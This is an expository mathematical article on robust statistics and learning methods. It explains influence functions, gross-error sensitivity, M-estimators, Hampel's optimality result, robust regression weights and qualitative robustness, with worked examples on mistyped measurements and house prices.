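# Bounded influence and qualitative robustness of learning methods

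## Estimators, learning methods and contaminated data

Robust statistics deals with data that are partly wrong or come from a slightly different source than the analyst assumes. Around 1970 the statistician Frank Hampel introduced two ways of judging whether an estimation method can cope with such data. The *influence function* measures how strongly a tiny share of bad data at one point moves the estimate. *Qualitative robustness* requires that a small change in the source of the data changes the behaviour of the estimate only slightly. Hampel worked with estimates that consist of a few numbers, such as an average or a measure of spread. Researchers later applied both notions to machine learning, where the result is a rule for making predictions.

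An *estimator* is a rule that turns any sample of data into an estimate of some unknown quantity. Suppose a laboratory measures the same length five times and gets 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres. The mean is 2.0, and so is the median, the middle value when the measurements are put in order. If someone mistypes the last value as 220, the mean rises to 45.56, which is far from all five entries. The median stays at 2.0 because the third value in order is unchanged. Whatever number replaces 2.2, the median lies between 1.9 and 2.0, while the mean can take any value.

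A learning method is an estimator whose output is a function. Its data are pairs $(x, y)$, for instance the size and age of a house ($x$) and its sale price ($y$). The method uses $n$ such pairs to produce a *predictor* $f$, which gives a prediction $f(x)$ for houses outside the sample. In *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, Hable and Christmann (2009) treat a support vector machine, a standard method for classification and regression, as an estimator whose values are functions in a typically infinite-dimensional space.

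To choose $f$, many learning methods use a *loss function* $L(x, y, f(x))$, which is large when the prediction is far from the observed $y$, and pick the function with the smallest average loss over the sample. In the simplest case, the predictor is a single constant $a$. Squared loss $(y - a)^2$ then gives the mean of the $y$ values, and absolute loss $|y - a|$ gives their median. With the mistyped length in the sample, the best constant predictor is therefore 45.56 under squared loss but 2.0 under absolute loss.

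### From samples to distributions

Hampel's theory treats the estimate as a function of a probability distribution. Let $P$ be the distribution that generates the data, and let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the sample, where each $z_i$ is a number or a pair $(x_i, y_i)$. The *empirical distribution* puts weight $1/n$ on each data point:

$$P_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_{z_i},$$

where $\delta_z$ stands for the distribution with all its mass at the point $z$. A *statistical functional* is a map $T$ from probability distributions to estimates. The methods mentioned so far all have the form $T(P_n)$ for a suitable $T$:

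- For the mean, $T(P) = \int z \, dP(z)$. With $P_n$ in place of $P$, the integral becomes the ordinary average.
- For the median, $T(P)$ is a value $m$ such that at least half the mass lies at or below $m$ and at least half lies at or above it. Where several values qualify, a convention such as taking the midpoint settles the matter.
- For a support vector machine, $T(P)$ is the function $f$ in a space $H$ that minimises $\int L(x, y, f(x)) \, dP(x, y) + \lambda \|f\|_H^2$. The integral is the expected loss. The other term penalises complicated functions, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. With $P_n$ in place of $P$, the expected loss becomes the average loss over the sample.

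$T(P)$ is the answer the method would give with unlimited data from the right source, and $T(P')$ is the answer it would give with unlimited data from a slightly wrong source $P'$. The difference between them is the effect of the bad data alone. It excludes sampling error, which makes $T(P_n)$ differ from $T(P)$ even when every value is correct.

Some methods are not fixed functionals of the empirical distribution $P_n$. Such a functional depends only on which values occur and in what proportions. Duplicating every data point does not change $P_n$, so it should not change the estimate. The usual sample variance, with $n - 1$ in the denominator, fails this check, though the discrepancy vanishes as the sample grows. A method that lowers $\lambda$ as $n$ grows applies a different functional at each sample size. A neural network trained from random initial weights can give different predictors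 for the same dataset.

### Large errors in a few points, small errors in many

The standard model of bad data is *contamination*. It replaces $P$ by

$$(1 - \varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of bad data and $Q$ is any distribution whatever. One can picture the sampling as follows: before each observation nature tosses a biased coin, and with probability $\varepsilon$ the observation comes from $Q$ instead of $P$. For a learning method $Q$ is a distribution over pairs, so it can stand for wrong labels on correct inputs, for wrong inputs, or for pairs that somebody made up.

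In the mistyped length example, $P$ is the distribution of the four correct entries, whose mean is 1.95, the bad share is $\varepsilon = 1/5$, and $Q$ puts all its mass at 220. The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' means, so the result is $0.8 \times 1.95 + 0.2 \times 220 = 45.56$, as before. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, a $Q$ far enough out can move the mean as far as one likes. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, stated this formally: the mean, as a functional on probability distributions, is nowhere continuous. He thought it odd that statisticians had struggled with such functionals for decades, apparently without clearly recognising the problem, when physicists routinely ask for continuity or even differentiability.

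Hampel gathered the figures he could find on the size of $\varepsilon$ in practice. One source put the share of "wild shots" in engineering data at about 10%. Another considered anything from under 1% to 20% usual for industrial data, and mentioned as a rarity a set of some 3,000 points in which he could find nothing wrong. A spot check of medical records at a clinic found 8 to 12% gross errors. Readings of seismograms by different stations had 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected. Hampel concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values are normal. These reports are half a century old and concern data mostly written down by hand, so they are weak evidence of the share in a present-day training set, but they do show that $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is not an unusual assumption.

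The contamination model leaves out small errors that affect every observation. Suppose the true lengths vary continuously and the laboratory rounds each one to the nearest centimetre. No part of the recorded data then follows $P$ exactly, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be 1, though the harm is trivial. Similarly, if an instrument drifts and all five lengths come out 0.05 too high, the mean and the median both rise by only 0.05. To cover such errors, a theory needs a distance between distributions that is small when all the mass shifts slightly, and also when a little of the mass shifts far. Qualitative robustness uses such a distance, and Hable and Christmann accordingly describe a qualitatively robust method as one that tolerates both small errors in many observations and large errors in a small fraction of them.

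Hampel also noted that data may depart from a model because the analyst meant the model only as an approximation. Even in astronomy and geodesy, where samples of several thousand careful measurements exist, the errors have somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution. Although nobody made a mistake in such a case, one can still write the true distribution as a normal distribution mixed with a small proportion of a wider one.

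A competent analyst who looks at the data would throw the 220 out. Hampel counted the mean, combined with a sensible look at the data, among the robust procedures, and supposed that this habit had prevented many of the large losses one would otherwise expect. But he worried about the growing amount of data that computers process without any competent person looking at it. Some contamination also can't be seen by looking, and it matters a good deal.

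A deeper difficulty is that the formula $(1 - \varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$ does not identify which observations are wrong. A rare but correct value affects the functional in the same way as a typing error of the same size. Hampel's example is the distribution of incomes, where a few enormous values are real and the average depends on them. An estimator that discounts these values does not estimate the average income. When the average is needed, his advice was to take great care with the tails and "otherwise hope and pray". Robust methods suit problems in which the quantity of interest depends mainly on the bulk of the data.

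### From Tukey to Hampel

Statisticians worried about contaminated data before there was a theory of robustness. Huber (2002) notes in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that Simon Newcomb modelled measurement errors as mixtures of normal distributions in 1886, and that Arthur Eddington observed in 1914 that the mean absolute error may do better in practice than the supposedly optimal mean square error. The word "robustness" seems to have entered the literature with George Box's 1953 article on tests for comparing variances, according to Kafadar (2003) in *John Tukey and Robustness*.

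John Tukey's paper of 1960 on contaminated distributions supplied the example that convinced people. It returned to Eddington's old dispute with Ronald Fisher over how to measure spread. The candidates are the standard deviation, which squares the deviations from the mean, and the mean deviation, which averages their absolute values. Fisher had shown that for exactly normal data the mean deviation is only 88% efficient: it needs about 100 observations to reach the relative precision that the standard deviation reaches with 88. Tukey mixed a small share of a wider normal distribution, with three times the standard deviation, into a standard one:

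$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,N(0, 1) + \varepsilon\,N(0, 9).$$

He then asked how large $\varepsilon$ must be before the mean deviation becomes the better of the two. The answer is 0.18%, or fewer than two observations in a thousand, which no one would notice in a plot. (Stigler (2010) gives 0.8%, but Hampel's survey gives 0.0018 and credits the correction to Huber, and a direct calculation from the moments agrees with the smaller figure.) So little contamination is enough because the precision of the standard deviation depends on the fourth power of the deviations. At this value of $\varepsilon$, contamination multiplies the variance by $1 + 8\varepsilon$, an increase of about 1.4%, but it multiplies the average fourth power by $1 + 80\varepsilon$, an increase of about 14%.

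The mean loses less efficiency in Tukey's model, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ its efficiency in large samples is still only about 70%, and the median does better. A trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest 6% of the values before averaging, stays above roughly 95% for every share of contamination from zero to a tenth. An estimator can therefore protect against contamination and lose little efficiency when the data happen to be clean. This was probably as important for the reception of robust methods as the poor performance of the classical ones under contamination.

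Tukey had fixed $Q$ in advance. Peter Huber took the further step of letting it vary. Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), considered a normal distribution with a given share $\varepsilon$ of contamination and looked for the estimator of its centre whose variance in large samples is smallest in the worst case, over all symmetric $Q$. This is a *minimax* problem, since one minimises a maximum. The solution $\theta$ satisfies

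$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(x_i - \theta) = 0,$$

where $\psi(u) = u$ as long as $|u| \le k$, and $\psi(u)$ equals $k$ or $-k$ beyond that. An observation pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance, up to the limit $k$, and no harder however far away it lies. A very large $k$ gives back the mean, and as $k$ shrinks to zero the estimate approaches the median. On the mistyped sample with $k = 0.3$, the four good values pull in full and the 220 pulls with strength 0.3, so the equation reads $7.8 - 4\theta + 0.3 = 0$ and $\theta = 2.025$. On the correct sample the same estimator gives 2.0. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, considered this the founding paper of the field, because it contained the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to hold approximately.

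Huber's solution applies to one model and one measure of quality. In his 1968 doctoral thesis, Hampel studied estimators in general and described robustness in terms of continuity and derivatives. Huber later wrote that this idea was implicit in Tukey's paper, and found it curious that Tukey, who had a background in topology, left others to work it out.

Two journal papers grew out of this programme. Hampel (1974) studied the influence function, which is essentially the first derivative of an estimator. If a very small share of the data moves to the point $z$, the influence function measures how far the estimate moves per unit of that share. Its value at each $z$ is a number (or, for a learning method, a function), and one can then ask whether its size is bounded over all $z$. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, had defined a property that an estimator either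 has or lacks. An estimator has it if the distribution of the estimate stays close to what it was whenever the distribution of the data changes a little, through either kind of error and at every sample size. The definition does not give a figure for how close.

Bounded influence and qualitative robustness do not guarantee accuracy. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 7 has an influence function of zero everywhere and is qualitatively robust, but it is useless. Hampel's stated aim was to limit the damage from gross errors while staying nearly optimal when the model is exactly right. For a learning method, the second requirement is that the predictor should improve as data accumulate. Hampel's 1971 definition of qualitative robustness applied only to estimates made up of finitely many numbers, so Hable and Christmann rely on Cuevas's 1988 extension, which allows the estimate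 to be a function.

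## The influence function and its bound

Hampel's influence function takes contamination in its simplest form, with all the bad data at a single point $z$, and lets the share $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. For a statistical functional $T$ and a data distribution $P$,

$$\mathrm{IF}(z; T, P) = \lim_{\varepsilon \downarrow 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\delta_z\big) - T(P)}{\varepsilon}.$$

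If the influence function equals 3 at some $z$, then moving a thousandth of the mass to $z$ changes the estimate by about 0.003. Older papers often call the influence function the "influence curve", as Hampel did in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974).

The influence function is a directional derivative, called a Gâteaux derivative. The contaminated distribution equals $P + \varepsilon(\delta_z - P)$, so as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, the distribution moves from $P$ in a straight line towards $\delta_z$. The influence function is the rate at which $T$ changes at the start of that line. The limit takes $\varepsilon$ to zero only from above, because a negative $\varepsilon$ would usually put negative mass at $z$.

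Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, let $T(P)$ be an element of any Banach space, not just a number. A Banach space is a complete space of vectors or functions with a notion of length. For a support vector machine, the influence is a function, and its size is its length.

If $T$ is smooth enough for directional derivatives to add up, the influence of single points also determines the first-order effect of any distribution $Q$. The estimate changes at the rate $\int \mathrm{IF}(z; T, P)\,dQ(z)$ when $P$ moves towards $Q$. This rate is the average influence over the bad data, so it cannot exceed the largest influence of a single point. To first order in $\varepsilon$, therefore, no $Q$ does more harm than one that puts all its mass at the worst point.

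### The mean, the median and M-estimators

The mean needs no calculus. Under contamination at $z$ it equals $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon z$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $P$. The change is $\varepsilon(z - \mu)$, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\mathrm{IF}(z; \text{mean}, P) = z - \mu.$$

For the mistyped length, $\mu = 1.95$ and $z = 220$, so the influence is 218.05. A bad share of $\varepsilon = 1/5$ moves the mean by $218.05/5 = 43.61$, to 45.56. This calculation is exact because the mean is linear in the distribution. For most other estimators, the influence function gives an approximation that gets worse as $\varepsilon$ grows.

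The variance is one of these. Under contamination at $z$ it becomes $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(z-\mu)^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $P$. The derivative at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $(z-\mu)^2 - \sigma^2$. A point's influence on the variance, and therefore on the standard deviation, grows with the square of its distance from the mean, while its influence on the mean deviation grows only in proportion to the distance (for symmetric $P$). This is why Tukey found that a tiny share of wider errors reverses the efficiency ranking of the two. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, calculates that in Tukey's model the mean deviation is about twice as efficient as the standard deviation once contamination reaches 5%. Both influence functions are still unbounded, and a single point far enough out can make either estimate arbitrarily large.

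For the median, let $P$ have distribution function $F$ and a density $f$ that is continuous and positive at the median $m$. Suppose $z$ lies above $m$. Near $m$ the contaminated distribution function is $(1-\varepsilon)F$, because the extra mass sits further up. The new median $m_\varepsilon$ therefore satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)F(m_\varepsilon) = \tfrac12, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F(m_\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac12 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

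The median has to climb far enough for $F$ to rise by $\varepsilon/2$. Since $F$ has slope $f(m)$ there, the distance is about $\varepsilon/(2f(m))$. For $z$ below $m$ the same argument gives the same distance downwards. Hence

$$\mathrm{IF}(z; \text{median}, P) = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(z - m)}{2f(m)}.$$

The influence of a point $z$ on the median depends on which side of the median $z$ lies, but not on how far away it is. At the standard normal distribution, $f(m) = 0.399$ and the influence is $\pm 1.253$. For 10% contamination far above the median, the influence function predicts a shift of 0.125, and the exact shift is 0.140.

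Because the density is in the denominator, boundedness depends on $P$ as well as on the estimator. Suppose half the mass lies between $-2$ and $-1$ and the other half between 1 and 2. The median is then 0 by the midpoint convention. Any contamination on the right, however small, moves it past 1, so the quotient in the definition grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

Mean and median both belong to a larger class. An *M-estimator* is a functional that solves

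$$\int \psi(x, T(P))\,dP(x) = 0$$

for some chosen function $\psi$. Usually $\psi$ comes from minimising an expected loss, by setting the derivative to zero. Maximum likelihood is the special case in which $\psi$ is the derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter, a function that statisticians call the *score*.

To find the influence function, put the contaminated distribution into the equation and write $T_\varepsilon$ for its solution:

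$$(1-\varepsilon)\int \psi(x, T_\varepsilon)\,dP(x) + \varepsilon\,\psi(z, T_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon = 0$. The factor $(1-\varepsilon)$ contributes $-\int \psi(x, T(P))\,dP(x)$, which is zero by the definition of $T(P)$. The last term contributes $\psi(z, T(P))$. The integral depends on $\varepsilon$ only through $T_\varepsilon$, so by the chain rule it contributes $-D$ times the influence function, where

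$$D = -\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\int \psi(x, t)\,dP(x)\,\Big|_{t = T(P)}.$$

The result is

$$\mathrm{IF}(z; T, P) = \frac{\psi(z, T(P))}{D}.$$

The denominator $D$ does not depend on $z$, so if $D$ is not zero, an M-estimator's influence function is a constant multiple of $\psi$ and is bounded exactly when $\psi$ is. To get an influence function of a certain shape, one can therefore choose a $\psi$ with that shape.

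When the estimate is a centre, $\psi$ depends only on the residual $u = x - t$. The mean has $\psi(u) = u$ and $D = 1$. The median has $\psi(u) = \operatorname{sign}(u)$ and $D = 2f(m)$, which agrees with the direct calculation. Huber's estimator replaces residuals above $k$ with $k$ and those below $-k$ with $-k$, and $D$ is the probability that an observation lies within $k$ of the centre.

$\psi$ is bounded when the loss grows at most linearly in the residual. Christmann and Steinwart discuss two such losses besides the absolute and Huber losses. The logistic loss gives the smooth function $\psi(u) = \tanh(u/2)$. Vapnik's insensitive loss, common in support vector regression, counts residuals smaller than some tolerance $w$ as zero and grows linearly beyond it. Its $\psi$ is zero inside the tolerance and $\pm 1$ outside, so a point within $w$ of the centre has no influence.

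### Hampel's summary numbers

Hampel condensed the influence function into a few figures.

- The *gross-error sensitivity* is $\gamma^* = \sup_z |\mathrm{IF}(z; T, P)|$, the largest influence that any single point can have. If it is finite, the estimator has *bounded influence* at $P$, or is B-robust there (B for bias).
- The *local-shift sensitivity* is the largest value of $|\mathrm{IF}(y; T, P) - \mathrm{IF}(z; T, P)| / |y - z|$ over all pairs of different points. It measures the effect of moving an observation slightly, as rounding does.
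- The *rejection point* is the distance from the centre beyond which the influence function is zero. If there is no such distance, the rejection point is infinite.
- The *asymptotic variance* is $V = \int \mathrm{IF}(z; T, P)^2\,dP(z)$.

The last of these is about sampling error on clean data. Treating the empirical distribution $P_n$ as a slightly altered $P$ gives

$$T(P_n) - T(P) \approx \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IF}(z_i; T, P).$$

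The influences of points drawn from $P$ average to zero, so by the central limit theorem the error is approximately normal with variance $V/n$. This argument leaves out a remainder, which a directional derivative alone does not guarantee is small. Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, counted the influence curve among the basic heuristic tools of the subject. For the common estimators, one can prove this normal approximation separately. Nagy gives the variance of the median as $1/(4f(m)^2)$, which is the square of its influence.

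At the standard normal distribution the figures follow directly from the formula for $\psi/D$:

| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Local-shift sensitivity | Asymptotic variance | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Median | 1.253 | infinite | 1.571 | 64% |
| Huber, $k = 0.3$ | 1.272 | 4.24 | 1.362 | 73% |
| Huber, $k = 1.345$ | 1.637 | 1.22 | 1.053 | 95% |
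| Insensitive loss, $w = 0.5$ | 1.420 | infinite | 1.245 | 80% |
| Trimmed mean, 6% at each end | 1.767 | 1.14 | 1.033 | 97% |

Efficiency here is the variance of the mean, which is the best possible for exactly normal data, divided by the variance of the estimator. Huber's estimator with $k = 1.345$ has an efficiency of 95% and an influence of at most 1.637, which is why this constant has become conventional. It assumes that the data have standard deviation 1, so in practice one first divides the data by a robust estimate of their spread.

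Contamination also changes the variances, and it changes the mean's variance most because the mean's influence function is unbounded. Nagy calculates that if the bad data are normal with five times the standard deviation, the median has a lower variance than the mean once the share of bad data exceeds about 2.6%. If the bad data have infinite variance, the median has the lower variance at any share above zero.

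The median has infinite local-shift sensitivity because its influence function jumps at $m$, but the effect of moving one value slightly is still limited. With the lengths 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, raising the middle value by 0.05 raises the mean by only 0.01 and the median by the full 0.05. Shifting a single value by 0.05 cannot move the median by more than that.

All six estimators have an infinite rejection point, even the trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values. Suppose it drops the two largest of 30 values, and we add an enormous one. The number to drop hardly changes, so the new value is dropped and the second largest of the original values returns to the average. The estimate therefore rises by the same amount however large the new value is. At the normal distribution, the trimmed mean has the same influence function as a Huber estimator whose cut-off $k$ is at the trimming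 point.

### Adding one point to a sample

Nobody can observe an infinitesimal share of bad data, but anyone can add a point to a dataset and recompute. The *sensitivity curve*, which Christmann and Steinwart credit to Tukey, is

$$\mathrm{SC}_n(z) = n\,\big[T_n(z_1, \dots, z_{n-1}, z) - T_{n-1}(z_1, \dots, z_{n-1})\big].$$

If the estimator is a functional of the empirical distribution, the sensitivity curve is the quotient from the definition of the influence function, without the limit and with $P_{n-1}$ in place of $P$ and $\varepsilon = 1/n$. The value of $\varepsilon$ is $1/n$ because a point added to $n-1$ others has mass $1/n$ in the new empirical distribution.

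The laboratory's four correct lengths, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, have mean and median 1.95. When a fifth value $z$ is added, the sensitivity curve of the mean is $\mathrm{SC}_5(z) = z - 1.95$, the same as its influence function. The curve of the median is $-0.25$ when $z$ is below 1.9 and $0.25$ when $z$ is above 2.0. Between these values it rises with slope 5, where the influence function at a smooth distribution has a jump. The curve of Huber's estimator with $k = 0.3$ follows that of the mean up to $z = 2.325$ and then stays at 0.375. The estimator's influence function at the four lengths has the bound $k/D = 0.3$, which is smaller than 0.375 because it applies to an infinitesimal share of the data, while $z$ is one point in five.

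For smooth $\psi$, the sensitivity curve generally approaches the influence function as the sample grows, but for the median it does not. When $n - 1$ is even and $z$ is far out, $\mathrm{SC}_n(z)$ is $n$ times half the gap between the two middle values. That gap shrinks like $1/n$ but remains random, so the product does not converge to a constant. For normal data it fluctuates around 1.253 with a standard deviation of about the same size, even with a million observations.

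In *Sensitivity Analysis of M-Estimates*, Víšek studied how regression coefficients change when an observation is deleted rather than added. For M-estimators with continuous $\psi$, he bounded this change by a quantity proportional to the gross-error sensitivity. So the gross-error sensitivity, an infinitesimal quantity, controls a change that an analyst can compute on a finite dataset.

### The least variance under a bound

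The table shows a trade-off between low gross-error sensitivity and low variance. Hampel asked which estimator has the smallest asymptotic variance among those that return the right parameter when the model is exactly true and whose gross-error sensitivity is at most a given $c$.

Let the model consist of distributions $P_\theta$ with a single parameter $\theta$, and let $s(z)$ be the score, the derivative of the log density with respect to $\theta$. Being right at the model means that $T(P_\theta) = \theta$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives $\int \mathrm{IF} \cdot s\,dP_\theta = 1$, since a small change in $\theta$ moves the distribution in the direction of the score. We also know that the influence function averages to zero. Writing $g$ for the influence function, the problem is

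$$\text{minimise } \int g^2\,dP_\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int g\,dP_\theta = 0, \quad \int g s\,dP_\theta = 1, \quad |g| \le c.$$

The proof takes a few lines. For any numbers $\alpha > 0$ and $a$, expand the square in

$$\int \big(g - \alpha(s - a)\big)^2 dP_\theta = \int g^2\,dP_\theta - 2\alpha + \alpha^2 \int (s-a)^2\,dP_\theta.$$

The two equality constraints reduce the cross terms to $-2\alpha$. Only the first term on the right depends on $g$, so minimising the variance is the same as bringing $g$ as close as possible to $\alpha(s - a)$. Under the constraint $|g| \le c$, we can do this separately at each $z$ by setting $g(z)$ to $\alpha(s(z) - a)$ where that value lies between $-c$ and $c$, and to the nearer of $-c$ and $c$ elsewhere. It remains to choose $\alpha$ and $a$ so that the two equality constraints hold.

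The solution is thus the maximum likelihood score, shifted and cut off. Without a bound, $g$ is proportional to $s$, which gives maximum likelihood. Adding a bound changes how the estimator treats observations with extreme scores, while ordinary observations are treated almost as in maximum likelihood. The shift $a$ is zero for symmetric problems. In a skewed model, such as one for waiting times, cutting off the long tail without a shift would make the estimate too low even on clean data, and $a$ corrects this.

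For the centre of a normal distribution, the score is $z - \theta$, and clipping it gives Huber's $\psi$. Huber had reached the same estimator from his minimax problem. The table also illustrates the optimality. The insensitive loss with $w = 0.5$ has gross-error sensitivity 1.420 and efficiency 80%, while a Huber estimator with the same sensitivity ($k$ about 0.89) has efficiency 88%.

Since $1 = \int g s\,dP_\theta \le c \int |s|\,dP_\theta$, and the average of $|s|$ for a standard normal distribution is 0.798, the bound $c$ must be at least $1/0.798 = 1.253$. The median attains this minimum, and no estimator that is consistent at the normal model has a lower gross-error sensitivity. The theory does not determine which value between 1.253 and infinity to use. Users usually fix the efficiency at 95% and accept the resulting sensitivity, but this is a convention, and I know of no argument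 for preferring it to other choices.

### Linear regression

In linear regression the data are pairs $(x, y)$ with $y = x^\top\beta + e$, where $x$ is a vector of inputs, $\beta$ the vector of coefficients and $e$ an error. Let $r = y - x^\top\beta$ be the residual. Minimising an expected loss of the residual leads to the equation $\int \psi(r)\,x\,dP = 0$, in which the factor $x$ comes from differentiating $x^\top\beta$. The earlier derivation carries over, with a matrix in place of the number $D$:

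$$\mathrm{IF}(x, y) = \psi(r)\,D^{-1}x, \qquad D = \int \psi'(r)\,x x^\top dP.$$

A bounded $\psi$ limits the effect of a wrong $y$, but the influence of a pair still grows in proportion to the size of its inputs because of the factor $x$.

Suppose four houses have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4, in hundreds of square metres, and prices 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some unit of money. A line through the origin fits them perfectly with slope 1. A fifth house has size 2 and price 2, but someone enters its size as 200, in square metres. Least squares now gives a slope of 0.0107, and Huber's $\psi$ with $k = 0.5$ gives 0.0101, which is no better. In Huber's estimating equation, the wrong pair contributes a term of size $0.5 \times 200 = 100$ at slope 1, while the four correct pairs together can contribute at most $0.5 \times (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 5$. Both fitted lines pass almost exactly through the wrong point, so its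 residual is the smallest of the five in absolute value, and an analyst who looks for large residuals would suspect the correct houses.

A remedy that goes back to Colin Mallows multiplies each term by a weight $w(x)$ that falls as $x$ grows, so that $w(x)\|x\|$ stays bounded. The influence function becomes $w(x)\psi(r)D^{-1}x$, with a $D$ that includes the weight, and it is bounded in both $x$ and $y$. In the house example, with $w(x) = \min(1, 4/|x|)$, the wrong pair's term now has size $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. The equation becomes $30(1 - \beta) - 2 = 0$, which gives a slope of 0.933.

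Mallows weights also reduce the influence of correct observations with unusual inputs, which are often the most informative ones. If a genuine house of size 20 and price 20 replaces the wrong pair, it gets a weight of 0.2, and for small errors the slope estimate is only about 61% as efficient as least squares.

Roy Welsch and William Krasker let the weight depend on the residual as well. Taking the residual in units of the error's standard deviation, they solve

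$$\int w\,r\,x\,dP = 0, \qquad w = \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{|r|\,\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1} x}}\right), \qquad A = \int w^2 r^2\,x x^\top dP.$$

For normal errors, $r x$ is the score, so this again cuts off the score where it becomes too large. A pair with extreme inputs keeps its full weight if it lies close enough to the line. In the house example, simply capping $|r x|$ at 2 again gives a slope of 0.933 with the wrong pair, but the genuine large house keeps its full weight unless its residual exceeds 0.1.

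The matrix $A$ makes the weights independent of the units of the inputs. It also makes $c$ a bound on the influence relative to the estimator's own sampling error. For any estimator, the squared relative influence averages $p$, the number of coefficients, so $c$ must be at least $\sqrt{p}$, which is 10 when there are 100 coefficients.

Krasker-Welsch weights distort the slopes when the errors are skewed, as those of house prices tend to be. Their cut-off for the residual varies with $x$, so cutting a long upper tail lowers the fit by different amounts at different inputs. Mallows weights use the same cut-off everywhere, so if the errors are independent of the inputs, the intercept absorbs the whole shift.

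None of this is necessary when the inputs cannot be large. Kernel methods replace $x$ with a feature vector $\Phi(x)$, and Christmann and Steinwart note that the length of $\Phi(x)$ is bounded if the kernel is bounded, as the Gaussian kernel is.

### Redescending ψ functions

Huber's $\psi$ lets a length of 220 pull on the estimate as hard as one of 2.4, although the former is plainly a mistake. A *redescending* $\psi$ returns to zero for large residuals. Tukey's biweight, for instance, is

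$$\psi(u) = u\left(1 - \frac{u^2}{c^2}\right)^2 \text{ for } |u| \le c, \qquad \psi(u) = 0 \text{ for } |u| > c.$$

Its rejection point is $c$, and observations further out have no influence. Influence falls to zero gradually, whereas under a rule that deletes every value beyond some limit, a small shift across the limit makes a large difference.

With $c = 4.685$ the biweight has 95% efficiency at the normal distribution, the same as Huber's estimator with $k = 1.345$. Its gross-error sensitivity is 1.77, compared with 1.637 for Huber's estimator, and must be higher because Huber's estimator solves Hampel's problem. The biweight gives moderate outliers slightly more influence but ignores distant ones, which helps if gross errors tend to be far away. For some models, maximum likelihood also gives a redescending shape. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has such heavy tails that its score,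 $2u/(1+u^2)$, falls back towards zero.

In regression, a redescending $\psi$ alone does not bound the influence. The biweight gives zero weight to the wrong house, whose residual is $-198$ at slope 1. But a pair whose residual is inside the rejection point still has an influence proportional to $x$, which can be arbitrarily large.

The more serious drawback is that the estimating equation can have several solutions. For the five houses, the biweight with $c = 0.9$ has solutions at slopes 1 and 0.01. At slope 1, the four correct pairs have residual zero and the wrong pair's residual lies beyond the rejection point, so the equation holds. It also holds at slope 0.01, where the wrong pair has residual zero and the correct pairs have residuals of 0.99 or more, all beyond the rejection point. The influence function describes how one particular solution responds to contamination, but does not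 determine which solution to choose. Here the total loss is lower at slope 1, but an algorithm that starts from the least squares slope of 0.0107 will converge to 0.01. Users of redescending estimators therefore need a robust starting value from some other method.

The denominator $D$ can also cause problems, because $\psi$ has a negative slope on its way back to zero and observations in that region reduce $D$. If many observations lie there, $D$ can come close to zero and the influence of every other point becomes large. A slow descent makes this less likely.

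The derivative of a convex function never decreases, so convex losses avoid both problems but cannot produce a redescending $\psi$. Christmann and Steinwart restrict their theory of kernel regression to convex losses, for which the penalised problem has exactly one solution. With these losses, the influence of a distant outlier can be bounded but does not vanish.

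## Qualitative robustness and Hampel's theorem

The influence function describes the effect of a vanishing share of bad data at a single point. Qualitative robustness covers every distribution close to $P$, including those that arise when an instrument drifts or someone rounds each value. Defining it requires a notion of closeness between distributions.

### Weak convergence and the Prokhorov metric

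A sequence of distributions $P^{(1)}, P^{(2)}, \dots$ *converges weakly* to $P$ if

$$\int g\,dP^{(k)} \to \int g\,dP \quad \text{for every bounded continuous function } g.$$

The following two sequences of distributions both converge weakly to the distribution with all its mass at 0. In the first, all the mass of $P^{(k)}$ sits at the point $1/k$. This sequence converges because $g$ is continuous, so $g(1/k)$ approaches $g(0)$. In the second, a share $1 - 1/k$ of the mass sits at 0 and the remaining $1/k$ sits at the point $k$. This sequence converges because $g$ is bounded, so the contribution of the share $1/k$ to the integral shrinks to zero wherever that mass lies. A small shift of all the data and a large shift of a small share of the data are therefore both small changes in the sense of weak convergence.

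The *Prokhorov metric* turns this into a distance. For a set $A$, let $A^\varepsilon$ be the set of all points within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. Then

$$d_{\mathrm{Pro}}(P, Q) = \inf\{\varepsilon > 0 : P(A) \le Q(A^\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \text{ for all measurable } A\}.$$

Volker Strassen proved that the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when one can draw pairs of values, the first from $P$ and the second from $Q$, that lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other except with probability at most $\varepsilon$. So $\varepsilon$ limits both the size of the small errors and the share of the large ones.

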